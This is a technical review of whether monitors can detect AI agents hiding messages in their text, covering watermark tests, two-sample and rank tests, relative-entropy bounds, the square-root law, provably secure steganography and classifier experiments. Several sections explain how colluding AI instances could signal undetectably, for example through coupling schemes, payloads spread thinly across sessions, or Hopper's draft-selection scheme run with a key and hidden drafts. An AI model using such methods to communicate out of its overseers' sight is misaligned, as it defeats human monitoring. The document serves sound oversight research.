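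One possible reason is that SynthID-Text, like the schemes with a cache, doesn't mark a token if the same context has occurred before. The published software looks for earlier occurrences only in the model's answer. If a company's version also looks in the prompt, a prompt that contains "3 3 3" switches off the watermark at the word the test measures. Desyatirikov tested this change on an open model, Qwen2.5-3B. The test statistic fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the unmarked model, even though the watermark was still active elsewhere. The test can therefore miss an active watermark, but the experiment doesn't show whether Anthropic's software works this way.

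The test was hard to fix. When the prompt described the digits in words instead of writing them out, the test gave a false positive on the unmarked model, because mentioning a digit changed which fruit the model preferred. The final version gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without the spaces, so that the model itself would write the new context. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the share of answers naming the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. On Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet watermark, it varied by 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

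By November Anthropic had added watermarks to the other two models, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern close to Fable's and without any refusals. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no variation. Desyatirikov now considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's result. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence for this than the size of Fable's variation, because an open model without a watermark varied by 59 points on the same test.

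### Using the tests on agents

An operator who can copy an instance, with its prompt and history, can run the context test by asking the copy about fruit 9,000 times. If the instance always writes in a code that depends on the preceding words, the test might reveal it. But a sender may use the code only when it has something to report, or only in messages to its partner, in which case questions about fruit would not elicit it.

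The monitor may therefore have to rely on logs of real messages, which rarely contain the same prompt and history twice. Short contexts do recur: an agent might write "the" thousands of times, and a green list that depends on one preceding token would favour the same words each time. However, the word after "the" depends mostly on the subject, and the monitor can't vary the context in a log while keeping the subject constant, as the test does with its verbs and digits.

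The variety test could detect a sender whose key and payload together determine every word. If the operator restarted such an instance many times from the same point, it would keep writing the same text. The cache test is harder to adapt. An instance that reports each secret only once would behave differently the second time, but so might an honest instance that remembers its first answer.

Signalling only some of the time gives limited protection against these tests. Gloaguen and colleagues switched the watermark off for every second query on Llama3-8B, and the context test still detected it. But the variety test, with a list of 2,048 numbers, failed when they switched the watermark off at random for 5% of tokens. They also tried a version of Aaronson's watermark that is active only after a sufficiently unpredictable stretch of text. As they raised the threshold for unpredictability, the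 watermark became harder to detect even with the key, but the variety test lost power faster.

The context test can also miss a weak signal, however much data the tester collects. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament between candidates, and each round has its own key. In Desyatirikov's trials on the open model, ten answers per combination were always enough to detect a two-round watermark, but even 1,000 were rarely enough to detect a one-round watermark. The test only flags values that stand out from the model's natural variation between prompts, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce that variation.

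### Comparing the output with a clean copy

A monitor with a clean copy of the model, one that isn't using the code, can compare the two directly. The simplest comparison measures each token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the clean copy. Rinberg and colleagues describe filters that flag messages with unusually high average surprise, but note that a sender can evade them by making only word changes that keep the average low. For example, if two words are equally likely, the surprise is the same whichever one the sender picks.

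Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, observe that some watermarks raise measures of surprise and others lower them. Their detector therefore learns the direction from examples. It collects marked and unmarked texts from the provider and checks which group a new text resembles more, using both the text's surprise and features that a trained model extracts from it. This doesn't require the key, but it does require a provider who will switch the watermark on and off. Signallers won't do that for a monitor, but a monitor that had caught one pair of them could use their messages as examples when looking for others who use the same code.

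A two-sample test needs no examples of the code. It asks only whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one to check whether companies that sell access to open models really serve the original weights. Their test collects several answers to each prompt from both sources, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates

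D = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set, so D should be close to zero. The tester finds the cut-off for D by drawing both sets from the original model many times.

The test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. Some of these models had weights stored at lower precision, and others had a green-list watermark. The test can detect a watermark without the key because a fixed key favours the same words each time a prompt is repeated. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

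Logs usually contain only one answer to each prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers with the clean copy. The tester then scores every answer by how high its tokens rank when the clean copy orders possible tokens by probability, and finds where the logged answer's score falls among the 100. If the logged answers come from the same model, they are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, too many logged answers near the top, bottom or middle reveal a difference.

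Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over the full range of shares of answers from an altered model, from none to all. The average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 when a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules. The test also detected light fine-tuning (additional training) on 500 examples. It mostly missed models whose weights were stored with 8 bits, with an average power between 0.05 and 0.13.

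A test with one answer per prompt is badly suited to finding a keyed pattern. The Gumbel-max watermark, for example, preserves the model's probabilities, so if no context recurs, the logged answers should rank evenly among the clean ones. The two-sample test can detect the pattern because it repeats each prompt, but repeating prompts requires access to the sender or an exact copy of it. Some hidden signals provably escape every test of this kind.

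### Which copy is clean?

These comparisons all assume that the monitor knows what innocent output looks like. Anwar and colleagues object that nobody knows this for a model's written reasoning. They argue that collecting innocent samples is circular, and that normal reasoning varies considerably between models and training methods, so samples from one model may be a poor standard for another. They show a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 worded so strangely that it could be either a code or a harmless quirk of training. Their method avoids the problem by measuring whether a text helps its receiver more than it helps an equally capable outsider.

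Rinberg and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a language model generates text by a well-defined process, so any hidden message must make the output deviate from that process. On this view, an operator can run the logged prompt through its own copy of the model and obtain the exact probability of every token, so it doesn't need a collection of innocent texts.

This reply works when the tampering happens outside the model, for example when an intruder manipulates the sampling on a server, because the operator's weights and prompt are then clean. But a two-sample or rank test can only show that a large set of outputs looks right overall. To check an individual message, the operator needs the sampling seed.

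The reply is weaker when the code comes from a private instruction in the prompt, because replaying the full prompt reproduces the coded wording. Replaying the prompt without the instruction would expose the difference, but an operator who knew which line to remove would already have found the code. Removing lines at random doesn't solve this, because removing an innocent instruction also changes what the model writes.

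If the operator can't see the private prompt, perhaps because the agent belongs to another company, a replay without it will probably reveal a difference. Zhu and colleagues' test had high power against hidden system prompts, which supports this, although those prompts changed the model's behaviour drastically. But most useful agents have private information, such as a customer's records or a house style, and this would also make the outputs differ. A difference therefore wouldn't by itself show that the agent was signalling.

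Altered weights cause the same difficulty. If someone has secretly fine-tuned an open model to use a code, comparing it with the published weights can reveal that the model has changed. If the operator's own training produced the code, a replay on the same weights reproduces it. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case. The operator could use an earlier version of the model as the clean copy, but that comparison also picks up everything else the model has learned since. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, then tested it by having it continue Wikipedia articles. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. An operator who compared every newly trained agent with its predecessor would get an alarm for nearly all of them, whether or not they had a hidden code.

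The objection therefore holds in the cases that matter most for signalling between instances, where the code is part of what the model has learned or been told. But a two-sample test can work without an innocent sample. The operator can run the same instance many times, changing only the secret it might be passing on. If an agent knows whether a borrower is likely to default, the operator can reverse that fact in its notes and ask it to write an unrelated newsletter. A receiver can learn the secret from the newsletter only if the two versions differ in some way, and with enough runs a test can in principle find the difference. The operator has to guess which secret the agent is leaking and choose a task where an honest agent would have no reason to mention it.

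## How much hidden signalling can escape every test?

A test can find a hidden signal only if signalling changes how often the sender writes each text. The size of that change limits how well any test can work, including trained classifiers and tests not yet invented. Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure this change in 1998, and Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, used his measure to work out exactly when a hidden message is undetectable.

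### Cachin's measure

Let P(x) be the probability of text x under the cover distribution, and Q(x) its probability when the sender is signalling. The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible texts. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure if D is zero, and ε-secure if D is below some small number ε.

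Suppose an honest agent completes "The weather is" with "sunny" 50% of the time, "cold" 30% and "mild" 20%, while an agent with a code uses the same words 55%, 27% and 18% of the time. Then

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.27) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.18) = 0.005 nats

The value of D depends on what the monitor knows. Suppose a sender chooses between two equally likely words and picks the one on its private green list 64% of the time. A monitor with the key can compare that rate with the expected 50%, which gives a D of 0.04 nats per choice. A monitor without the key has to average over every key the sender might have, which gives an even split between the two words, so D is zero for a single choice. Over many choices, a reused key still produces a pattern that Gloaguen and colleagues' context test is designed to detect.

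### The ceiling on power

In effect, a test is a list of the texts it flags. Its false-positive rate is the total probability of those texts under P, and its power is their total probability under Q. The best possible list contains the texts that are more likely under Q than under P. For that list, the gap between power and false-positive rate equals the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

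No other list has a larger gap. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality adds that TV is at most √(D/2), so for every test

power ≤ false-positive rate + √(D/2)

With D = 0.005, the last term is 0.05, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate that examines one message at a time can catch at most 6% of signalling messages.

Even the best test can fall short of this ceiling. In the weather example the total variation distance is 0.05, and a monitor achieves that full difference between power and false-positive rate by flagging every message that contains "sunny". That catches 55% of signalling messages but also flags 50% of innocent ones. To bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, the monitor could flag one "sunny" message in fifty, chosen at random. The power is then 1.1%, and no other test with the same false-positive rate does better.

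### How evidence accumulates

If messages are independent, their relative entropies add. A hundred messages with D = 0.005 each have a total D of 0.5, which raises the ceiling on the gain to 0.5. At 400 messages the ceiling reaches 1 and no longer limits the gain.

The Chernoff–Stein lemma is a better guide for long logs. Suppose the monitor holds its power at some fixed level, such as 50%. According to the lemma, the lowest false-positive rate it can reach with n messages falls roughly like e^(−nD′), where D′ is the relative entropy with P and Q swapped. For slight differences D and D′ are almost equal, and in the weather example both round to 0.005. To reach a false-positive rate of 0.001, the monitor needs about

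n = ln(1000)/0.005 ≈ 1,400 messages

This estimate is rough because the lemma leaves out terms that still matter at such lengths. Here the best test counts how often the agent writes "sunny", so the exact power is easy to calculate. With 1,400 messages and a false-positive rate just under 0.001, it is about 73%. With 1,000 messages it is about 51%.

| D per message (nats) | Largest gain from one message | Messages for a false-positive rate of 0.001 |
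|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 140 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 1,400 |
| 0.0005 | 0.016 | 14,000 |
| 0.00005 | 0.005 | 140,000 |

The numbers in the last column are for a monitor that knows both distributions, P and Q, because the best test adds up ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over the messages. A monitor with the model and the prompt can calculate P, but it would normally need to know the code to calculate Q.

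Errors in P are more dangerous, because they cause false alarms. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, warns that statistical models of innocent images are very inaccurate, and a monitor's model of text could have the same problem. Suppose the monitor assumes that honest agents write "sunny" 50% of the time when the true figure is 53%. The test on 1,400 messages would then flag about 19% of honest agents instead of the intended 0.1%. With 14,000 messages, it would flag nearly all of them.

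### Combining weak scores

In practice, a monitor is more likely to have a rough suspicion score for each message than two exact distributions. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker (2006) studied pooled steganalysis, which combines such scores. The motivating example is a suspect who may have split a hidden file among thousands of pictures on a hard disk. Testing each picture separately would produce many false alarms even on an innocent disk, and one picture rarely contains enough evidence to detect hidden data at a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

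The best way to combine the scores depends on how the sender spreads the payload. Suppose the scores of innocent messages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a log contains 1,000 messages. One sender spreads its payload evenly, which raises every score by 0.1. Another puts the same payload into ten messages, which raises each of their scores by 10. If the monitor averages the scores, the expected z is about 3.2 for both senders. If it instead counts how many scores are positive, the expected z is about 2.5 for the first sender and 0.3 for the second.

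Ker worked out the sender's best strategy against each rule, assuming that a payload raises a message's score in proportion to its size and doesn't change the spread of scores. If the monitor counts positive scores, the sender should fill a few messages completely and leave the rest alone. If the monitor averages the scores, it makes no difference how the sender divides the payload among messages.

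Looking for unusually high scores would expose the second sender at once, unless innocent messages sometimes score that high too. Ker found that common image detectors produce so many outliers that the variance of their scores may be infinite. If it is, averaging is less effective. Pooling 1,000 messages strengthens the evidence 10-fold for a typical heavy-tailed distribution (tail index 1.5), compared with 32-fold when the variance is finite. Ker later described the contest as a game with no "pure" solution, meaning that whatever fixed strategies the two sides choose, at least one side would do better by switching.

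### The square-root law

Pooling makes it hard for an imperfect sender to keep signalling at a steady rate. If an innocent sender makes 10,000 even choices between two words, the number of times it picks the first word has a standard deviation of 50. A signaller that uses 1,000 of those choices for its payload, and picks the first word 60% of the time in them, adds 100 to the count on average, or two standard deviations.

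If the signaller makes a million choices and again uses a tenth of them to signal, it adds 10,000 to the word's count, which now has a standard deviation of 500. Any monitor counting the word would notice a shift of 20 standard deviations. To stay at two standard deviations, the signaller can use only 10,000 choices, so a hundred times as much text lets it hide only ten times as much signalling.

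Under the square-root law of steganography, the payload that a sender can hide safely grows with the square root of the amount of text. The law holds because D grows with the square of a small shift in word frequency. Shifting a word's frequency from 50% to 55% gives a D of 0.005, but shifting it to 50.5% gives only 0.00005. If a sender spreads m payload choices over n choices in total, the average shift is proportional to m/n. The total D is then proportional to n(m/n)², or m²/n, which stays constant only if m grows in proportion to √n.

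Ker states the simplest version of this limit as a theorem about n independent random bits. If the amount of hidden signalling grows faster than √n, then as n increases, some detector becomes as accurate as the monitor wants. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

The theorem applies only if the hidden payload changes the distribution, so it does not cover perfect schemes. The items in the data must also be independent or, in an extended version from 2009, form a Markov chain, in which each item depends only on the one before it. Ker conjectured that the law also holds when the dependence between items fades exponentially with distance. Natural text may not meet that condition, since a name on the first page can reappear on the thirtieth.

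The law also requires the length of the secret key to grow at least in proportion to the payload. If the key is much shorter, an accurate detector exists even for payloads that would otherwise be undetectable under the law.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports experiments on images that closely agree with the law for three hiding methods and four detection methods. But a sender that knows which detector the monitor uses can exceed the law's limit. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, describe earlier experiments in which the sender ran the monitor's detector and hid its payload in the images whose scores barely changed. In collections of up to 16,000 images, the safe payload grew roughly like n^0.85, where n is the number of images. At that rate, a hundred times as many images can hold about fifty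 times as much. When the two sides used different detectors, the payload generally grew more slowly, whichever detector was better. These results are about particular detectors, so they don't contradict a theorem about the best possible detector.

The square-root law favours a signaller with a small payload. If the signaller in the example hides its original 1,000 payload choices among a million, it adds 100 to a count with a standard deviation of 500, so a monitor that pools all the choices finds a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations. Ghanem describes spreading a payload across sessions as an evasion that current detectors of agent collusion largely miss. Pooling the sessions helps, but if the payload is small and the agents write enough, no text-only test will recover the signal.

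### Senders that leave no trace

The square-root law doesn't apply to a sender whose text follows the cover distribution exactly. Suppose the model gives "begin" and "start" a probability of exactly 0.5 each. The sender and receiver share a secret list of random bits and use each bit once. If the next payload bit equals the next bit on the list, the sender writes "begin", and otherwise it writes "start". The receiver recovers the payload bit by comparing the word with its own copy of the list.

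The secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so "begin" appears with probability 0.5 whatever the payload, and independently of every other choice. Every text is therefore exactly as likely as it would be if the sender hid nothing. Any test flags signallers and innocent senders equally often, so its power equals its false-positive rate. This remains true even if the tester has a longer log, a faster computer or advance knowledge of the payload.

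Most word choices are not even, but the idea still works. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for the encrypted payload and the words, with totals that match the probabilities each would have on its own. If "begin" has a probability of 0.6 and "start" 0.4, one coupling with a payload bit is:

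| Encrypted bit | "begin" | "start" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

To send a 0, the sender writes "begin". To send a 1, it writes "start" 80% of the time and "begin" 20% of the time. If the receiver reads "start", the bit is 1, and if it reads "begin", 0 is five times as likely as 1. The sender can use later words to resolve the ambiguity.

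Other tables with the same totals are equally undetectable but may carry less information. If each cell were the product of its row and column totals, the receiver would learn nothing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues show that a table with fixed totals, called a coupling, carries the most information when its joint entropy is as low as possible. The table above meets this condition and carries about 0.61 bits per word. Finding the best coupling is hard for large tables, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest joint entropy and still preserve the totals exactly.

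iMEC, a method of this kind, was tested on a language model (GPT-2), a speech model and an image model. Its measured relative entropy was about the size of the computer's rounding errors, while three older methods had values many orders of magnitude larger. iMEC also generally hid more information than those methods. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that iMEC's receiver gets some bits wrong and that the computation is slow for a full vocabulary.

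*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes a simpler method, by Ding and colleagues, that relies on random numbers shared by the sender and receiver. The sender takes a random number r between 0 and 1 and finds the words that r and r + ½ point to, wrapping round at 1. If the words differ, the sender writes the first to send a 0 or the second to send a 1. If they are the same, the sender writes that word and sends no bit. Both numbers are uniformly distributed, so each word keeps its usual frequency. When one word has a probability of 0.9, the two numbers point to different words only 20% of the time.

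Yan and colleagues list four schemes for language models that preserve the distribution exactly, including these two. The payload in a perfect scheme can grow in direct proportion to the length of the text. Wang and Moulin proved this for independent data in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. In earlier perfect schemes, the rate shrank towards zero as the text got longer. Ghanem's analysis of agents assumes that signallers can reduce D only by sending fewer bits, but a perfect scheme avoids that trade-off.

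The schemes for language models usually require a receiver that can recompute the model's probabilities. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the receiver doesn't need them. Each token is an even choice between two tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary, and the receiver doesn't know which two. The sender and receiver split the vocabulary into halves in advance, and the sender can signal whenever the two tokens fall in different halves. This gives about half a bit per token, while a receiver that knew both tokens could get a full bit. The analysis assumes that the sender can see the probabilities for a whole block of tokens before writing any of them, as some newer kinds of language model allow. The total variation distance isn't exactly zero, but it tends to zero as the blocks get longer.

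### No test, or no feasible test

In the "begin" and "start" scheme, the secret list needs one fresh bit for every payload bit. Practical schemes avoid this by stretching a short key into a long stream of bits that look random. This weakens the guarantee, because a monitor with unlimited computing power could detect the signalling by trying every key until the word choices turned into a sensible message. However, no real computer could try every possible 128-bit key.

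*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that a scheme can meet this weaker guarantee. The paper defines security through a game in which the warden can draw as many innocent messages as she likes. She then gets access to a source that is either the steganographic encoder or an innocent sender, and she can choose the payloads. The scheme is secure if no efficient warden can tell which source she has much better than by guessing.

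Their first scheme needs only a sender that can draft messages and a key shared with the receiver:

1. The key assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible message, and it changes the assignment at each turn.
2. The sender drafts a message. If its assigned value equals the bit to be sent, the sender sends it.
3. Otherwise the sender drafts a second message and sends that one, whatever its value.

When drafts rarely repeat, the first one has the right value half the time, and when it doesn't, the second one does half the time. The receiver therefore gets the right bit about 75% of the time, and an error-correcting code corrects the errors. If the assignments were truly random, whether the sender kept a draft would not depend on what the draft said, so the messages it sent would follow its usual distribution exactly.

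In reality, a keyed function generates the assignments. Hopper and colleagues prove that any warden who could spot the encoder could also tell the keyed function from a random one. Cryptographers routinely assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, then no efficient test can distinguish certain keyed functions from random ones.

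An AI agent could try this scheme without knowing its own token probabilities if it had a key, a tool for running code and a place to write drafts hidden from the monitor. But the proof requires independent drafts, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of their constructions. They note that a human may be unable to produce independent drafts and that a real warden would exploit this. A model that writes its second draft with the first still in view has the same problem. The messages must also go out at natural times, because the definition treats timing as part of the cover.

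*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves a similar result for watermarks. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send any prompts and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. This result also assumes that one-way functions exist.

The scheme starts each answer with ordinary random sampling and tracks the text's empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the text so far. Once this is high enough, the text becomes the seed for a keyed function that supplies the random numbers for later tokens. If the threshold were 128 bits and the model's choices averaged one bit per token, roughly the first 128 tokens would be unmarked. After that much randomness, two answers almost never share a seed, even if the prompts are identical. Green lists and Aaronson's watermark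 use only the last few tokens as the seed, and these often recur.

A detector with the key detects any stretch of marked text that has enough empirical entropy, and it almost never flags text written without the key. Two instances with such a key could signal by switching the watermark on and off between blocks of text, and no efficient test would detect the signal without the key.

Gloaguen and colleagues could still detect watermarks from the outside because most existing watermarks don't meet this strict definition of undetectability. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists four well-known schemes that don't meet it, including the original green-list watermark and Aaronson's. Aaronson's preserves the model's probabilities, but its repeated answers make it detectable.

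### Where the guarantees stop

All the proofs about secret signalling described so far assume that the sender and receiver share a secret that the monitor doesn't have. Copies of one model don't share such a secret by default. Backes and Cachin relax this requirement in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* by using a public-key scheme, in which the sender needs only a key that the receiver can publish and the receiver keeps the matching private key. The receiver would still have to create the private key where the monitor can't see it and get the public key to the sender without arousing suspicion.

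The text also needs enough entropy. Hopper and colleagues require every message to have a probability below one half. Christ and colleagues' watermark leaves predictable passages unmarked, which makes it harder to read but no easier to detect. A signaller that had to send a message in predictable text couldn't skip those passages and would have to write something unlikely.

Perfect security also requires the signaller to imitate the operator's deployed system exactly. In the weather example, suppose the deployed software samples at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of "sunny" from 0.50 to 0.57, but the signaller imitates the model at a temperature of 1. D is then about 0.012 nats per word, and a monitor that knew both settings would need about 580 such words for a false-positive rate of 0.001. If the deployed software only picks from the 40 most likely tokens, a single token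 from outside that list reveals the signaller. Ker doubts that senders can know the exact distribution of real images, but a sender who has a language model's weights, the full prompt and the sampling settings can know the exact distribution of its text.

An AI instance that can't control the sampling is less able to hide its signals. Its word frequencies will change unless it can calculate and follow a secret pattern that looks random. If they change, the square-root law limits how much it can signal without being detected, so the realistic way to avoid detection is to hide a small message in a lot of text.

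Finally, the receiver needs the text exactly as the sender wrote it, and even copying it can cause errors. If the sender wrote "un" and "happy" as two tokens and the receiver's software reads "unhappy" as one, the receiver may decode everything after it incorrectly. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies, and only SyncPool removes all such errors without changing the model's output distribution. A monitor can also destroy a hidden signal without detecting it, by deliberately altering messages. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable.

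## What have experiments on hidden messages in model text found?

In theory, no text-only test can detect a sender that matches the cover distribution exactly, but any mismatch leaves evidence that builds up over a long log. Experiments can show how close real senders come to an exact match. Most test hiding schemes that people programmed, with full control over how the model picks its tokens. Fewer test what a model can hide using only its instructions or training, which is closer to an AI instance's situation.

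### How a trained classifier works

The usual detector in this research is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell texts with a payload from texts without one. It gives each text x a score f(x) and flags the text if the score reaches a cut-off τ. Training adjusts the numbers inside f until texts with a payload tend to score high and innocent texts low. A classifier has no key, so researchers can't calculate in advance how often it will flag an innocent text and have to measure that on texts left out of training.

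Yan and colleagues review 60 of these detectors and 148 hiding methods. Some detectors process a text word by word and learn what usually comes next, so an improbable sequence stands out. Others check short fragments for rare combinations of neighbouring words, or link words and sentences into a graph to find unusual patterns across longer passages. Many newer detectors add a small classifier to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Only five of the 60 can use large language models. One gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and prompts it to classify whether a new sentence hides a message.

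Researchers usually test a classifier on equal numbers of innocent texts and texts with a payload. Accuracy is the share of all texts it labels correctly. Recall is another name for power, and precision is the share of flagged texts that carry a payload. If a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 texts with a payload and 100 of 1,000 innocent ones, its accuracy, recall and precision are all 90%.

If only 1% of the messages in a real log carry a payload, the same classifier still has an accuracy of 90%, but its precision falls to about 8%. A program that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 99%, so accuracy is informative only when there are about as many messages with a payload as without one.

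### What the test sets leave out

Most of the test sets are old. Of the 60 detectors, 46 were tried on a collection of tweets from 2009, 43 on film reviews from IMDB, and 31 on American news articles. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding schemes date from 2019 or 2020. "Undetected" in this literature can therefore mean undetected by a small network that predates current language models.

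The usual way of building a test set has a more serious problem. Researchers take sentences from one of these collections as the innocent texts, then give the opening words to a hiding program, which writes the texts with a payload. As a result, people wrote nearly all the innocent texts and a machine wrote all the others. A classifier can score well on such a set by recognising machine writing, without detecting the payload. That doesn't help a monitor of AI instances, because everything in its log is machine writing.

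A classifier can also fail when the subject changes. One trained on film reviews learns which words are normal in film reviews, and it may treat an ordinary message about invoices as strange. Yan and colleagues list several detectors designed to reduce this loss of accuracy, for example by looking for features that stay the same across domains. The survey can't give a single figure for how much accuracy a classifier loses in a new domain, because it collects published results without rerunning the experiments, and the underlying papers use different models, texts and detectors.

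Someone monitoring AI agents could avoid part of the problem by training a classifier on those agents' messages. They would still need examples that carry a payload, and to make these they would have to guess how the agents might encode it.

### Near-chance accuracy on the range-coding scheme

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* reports a fairer test, using a scheme that leaves the probability of every token unchanged. The researchers generated the innocent texts by ordinary sampling from the same models that produced the texts with a payload. They gave both texts in each pair the same number of tokens, so length could not distinguish them. They then trained three classifiers, each based on BERT or its successor RoBERTa, to tell the two kinds of text apart. For each language model, they used 3,000 texts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.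 The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

| Classifier | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 49.3% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa, base | 51.1% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| RoBERTa, large | 48.9% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

An accuracy of 50% means failure because a program that ignored the texts and tossed a coin would do equally well. More exactly, on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of text,

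accuracy = ½ + (power − false-positive rate)/2

The gap between power and false-positive rate can't exceed the total variation (TV) distance, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2. If hiding a payload doesn't change the distribution, TV is zero and every classifier has an expected accuracy of 50%. An accuracy far below 50% would still be useful to a monitor, who could reverse the classifier's answers.

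Chance explains the small differences in the table. On 1,000 test texts, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and all nine results lie within 1.7 standard deviations of 50%. The classifiers did no better against SparSamp, another scheme that preserves the probabilities. Their accuracies were between 47.6% and 51.8%.

Three human evaluators did no better when they judged 250 texts with a payload and 250 without. Their accuracy was 47.8% for GPT-2, 46.6% for OPT and 50.6% for Llama. The researchers also compared perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Median perplexity was slightly higher with a payload than without for GPT-2 (82.8 versus 81.1) and slightly lower for OPT (72.7 versus 74.1).

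A hidden message can be detectable even if the text has low perplexity. Ordinary sampling sometimes picks unlikely words, so a text that avoids them reads smoothly but has unusual statistics. Yan and colleagues describe this as a conflict between making text read naturally and matching the statistics of ordinary model output.

### How much the near-chance result proves

By themselves, the classifier scores are weak evidence that the scheme is undetectable. Training adjusted each classifier only a few dozen times, since it used 20 passes through 3,000 texts in batches of 2,048. The comparison also includes only schemes that preserve the probabilities. A trial on a scheme with a known flaw would have shown whether the classifiers could detect anything after so little training.

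A test set of 1,000 texts is also too small to reveal a slight advantage over guessing. Suppose a classifier flags 51% of texts with a payload and 49% of texts without one. Its true accuracy is 51%, which this experiment couldn't have distinguished from chance. But a monitor that knew the 49% figure could count flags over a long log, and after about 6,000 independent messages with payloads, the average z-score would reach 3.1, or a p-value of 0.001.

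The proof rules out such an advantage for range coding. If the software follows the scheme exactly and its random numbers are good enough, a token-level test cannot detect a hidden message, even when the tester has the model and the prompt. The experiment mainly checks that the software has no obvious fault.

The range-coding test removed one clue that a real monitor might have. Yan and colleagues note that hiding programs usually stop as soon as the payload is complete, which can leave a text that breaks off mid-sentence. The innocent texts in the test stopped at the same length, so many of them broke off too. In an agent's log, where other messages end properly, a monitor could notice an unfinished sentence without any statistics.

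The cover distribution in the experiment is also unusual. The three models date from 2019 to 2023, and the software sampled from their entire vocabulary at a temperature of 1. Matching GPT-2's output doesn't help a sender whose messages are supposed to come from a much better model. Yan and colleagues criticize the field on similar grounds, arguing that a scheme can match a language model perfectly and still produce text that a reader would find odd in the place where it is actually used.

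Some well-known older schemes leave detectable statistical traces. The range-coding study measured their relative entropy per token, D, on GPT-2. The last column below applies the rule n = ln(1000)/D, with D converted to nats, for a monitor with a target false-positive rate of 0.001.

| Scheme | Relative entropy per token (bits) | Tokens needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.042 | 240 |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.0020 | 5,100 |
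| ADG | 0.00016 | 62,000 |
| Range coding | 0 | no number is enough |

Like the earlier estimates from this rule, these lengths assume a monitor that knows both distributions. The table still shows that steganography schemes differ widely in how much text is needed to detect them. Such a monitor could detect one scheme within a page, would need a book to detect another, and would never detect range coding.

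### A small trace in rewritten text

A sender may also start from an existing text and rewrite it to add a payload. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, studies how much this must change the text. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If M₁ is the original, P the payload and M₂ a rewritten version that keeps the original's meaning, then

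K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length. Apart from a small correction, the rewritten text has to be more complex than the original by at least the complexity of the payload, however cleverly the sender spreads it.

No program can calculate K in general, so Shportko substituted Binoculars, a score based on a ratio of perplexities. In 300 paired samples from one hiding scheme, the score shifted as the theory predicted (t = 5.11, p < 0.000001), so the hidden messages left a difference that a token-level test could detect.

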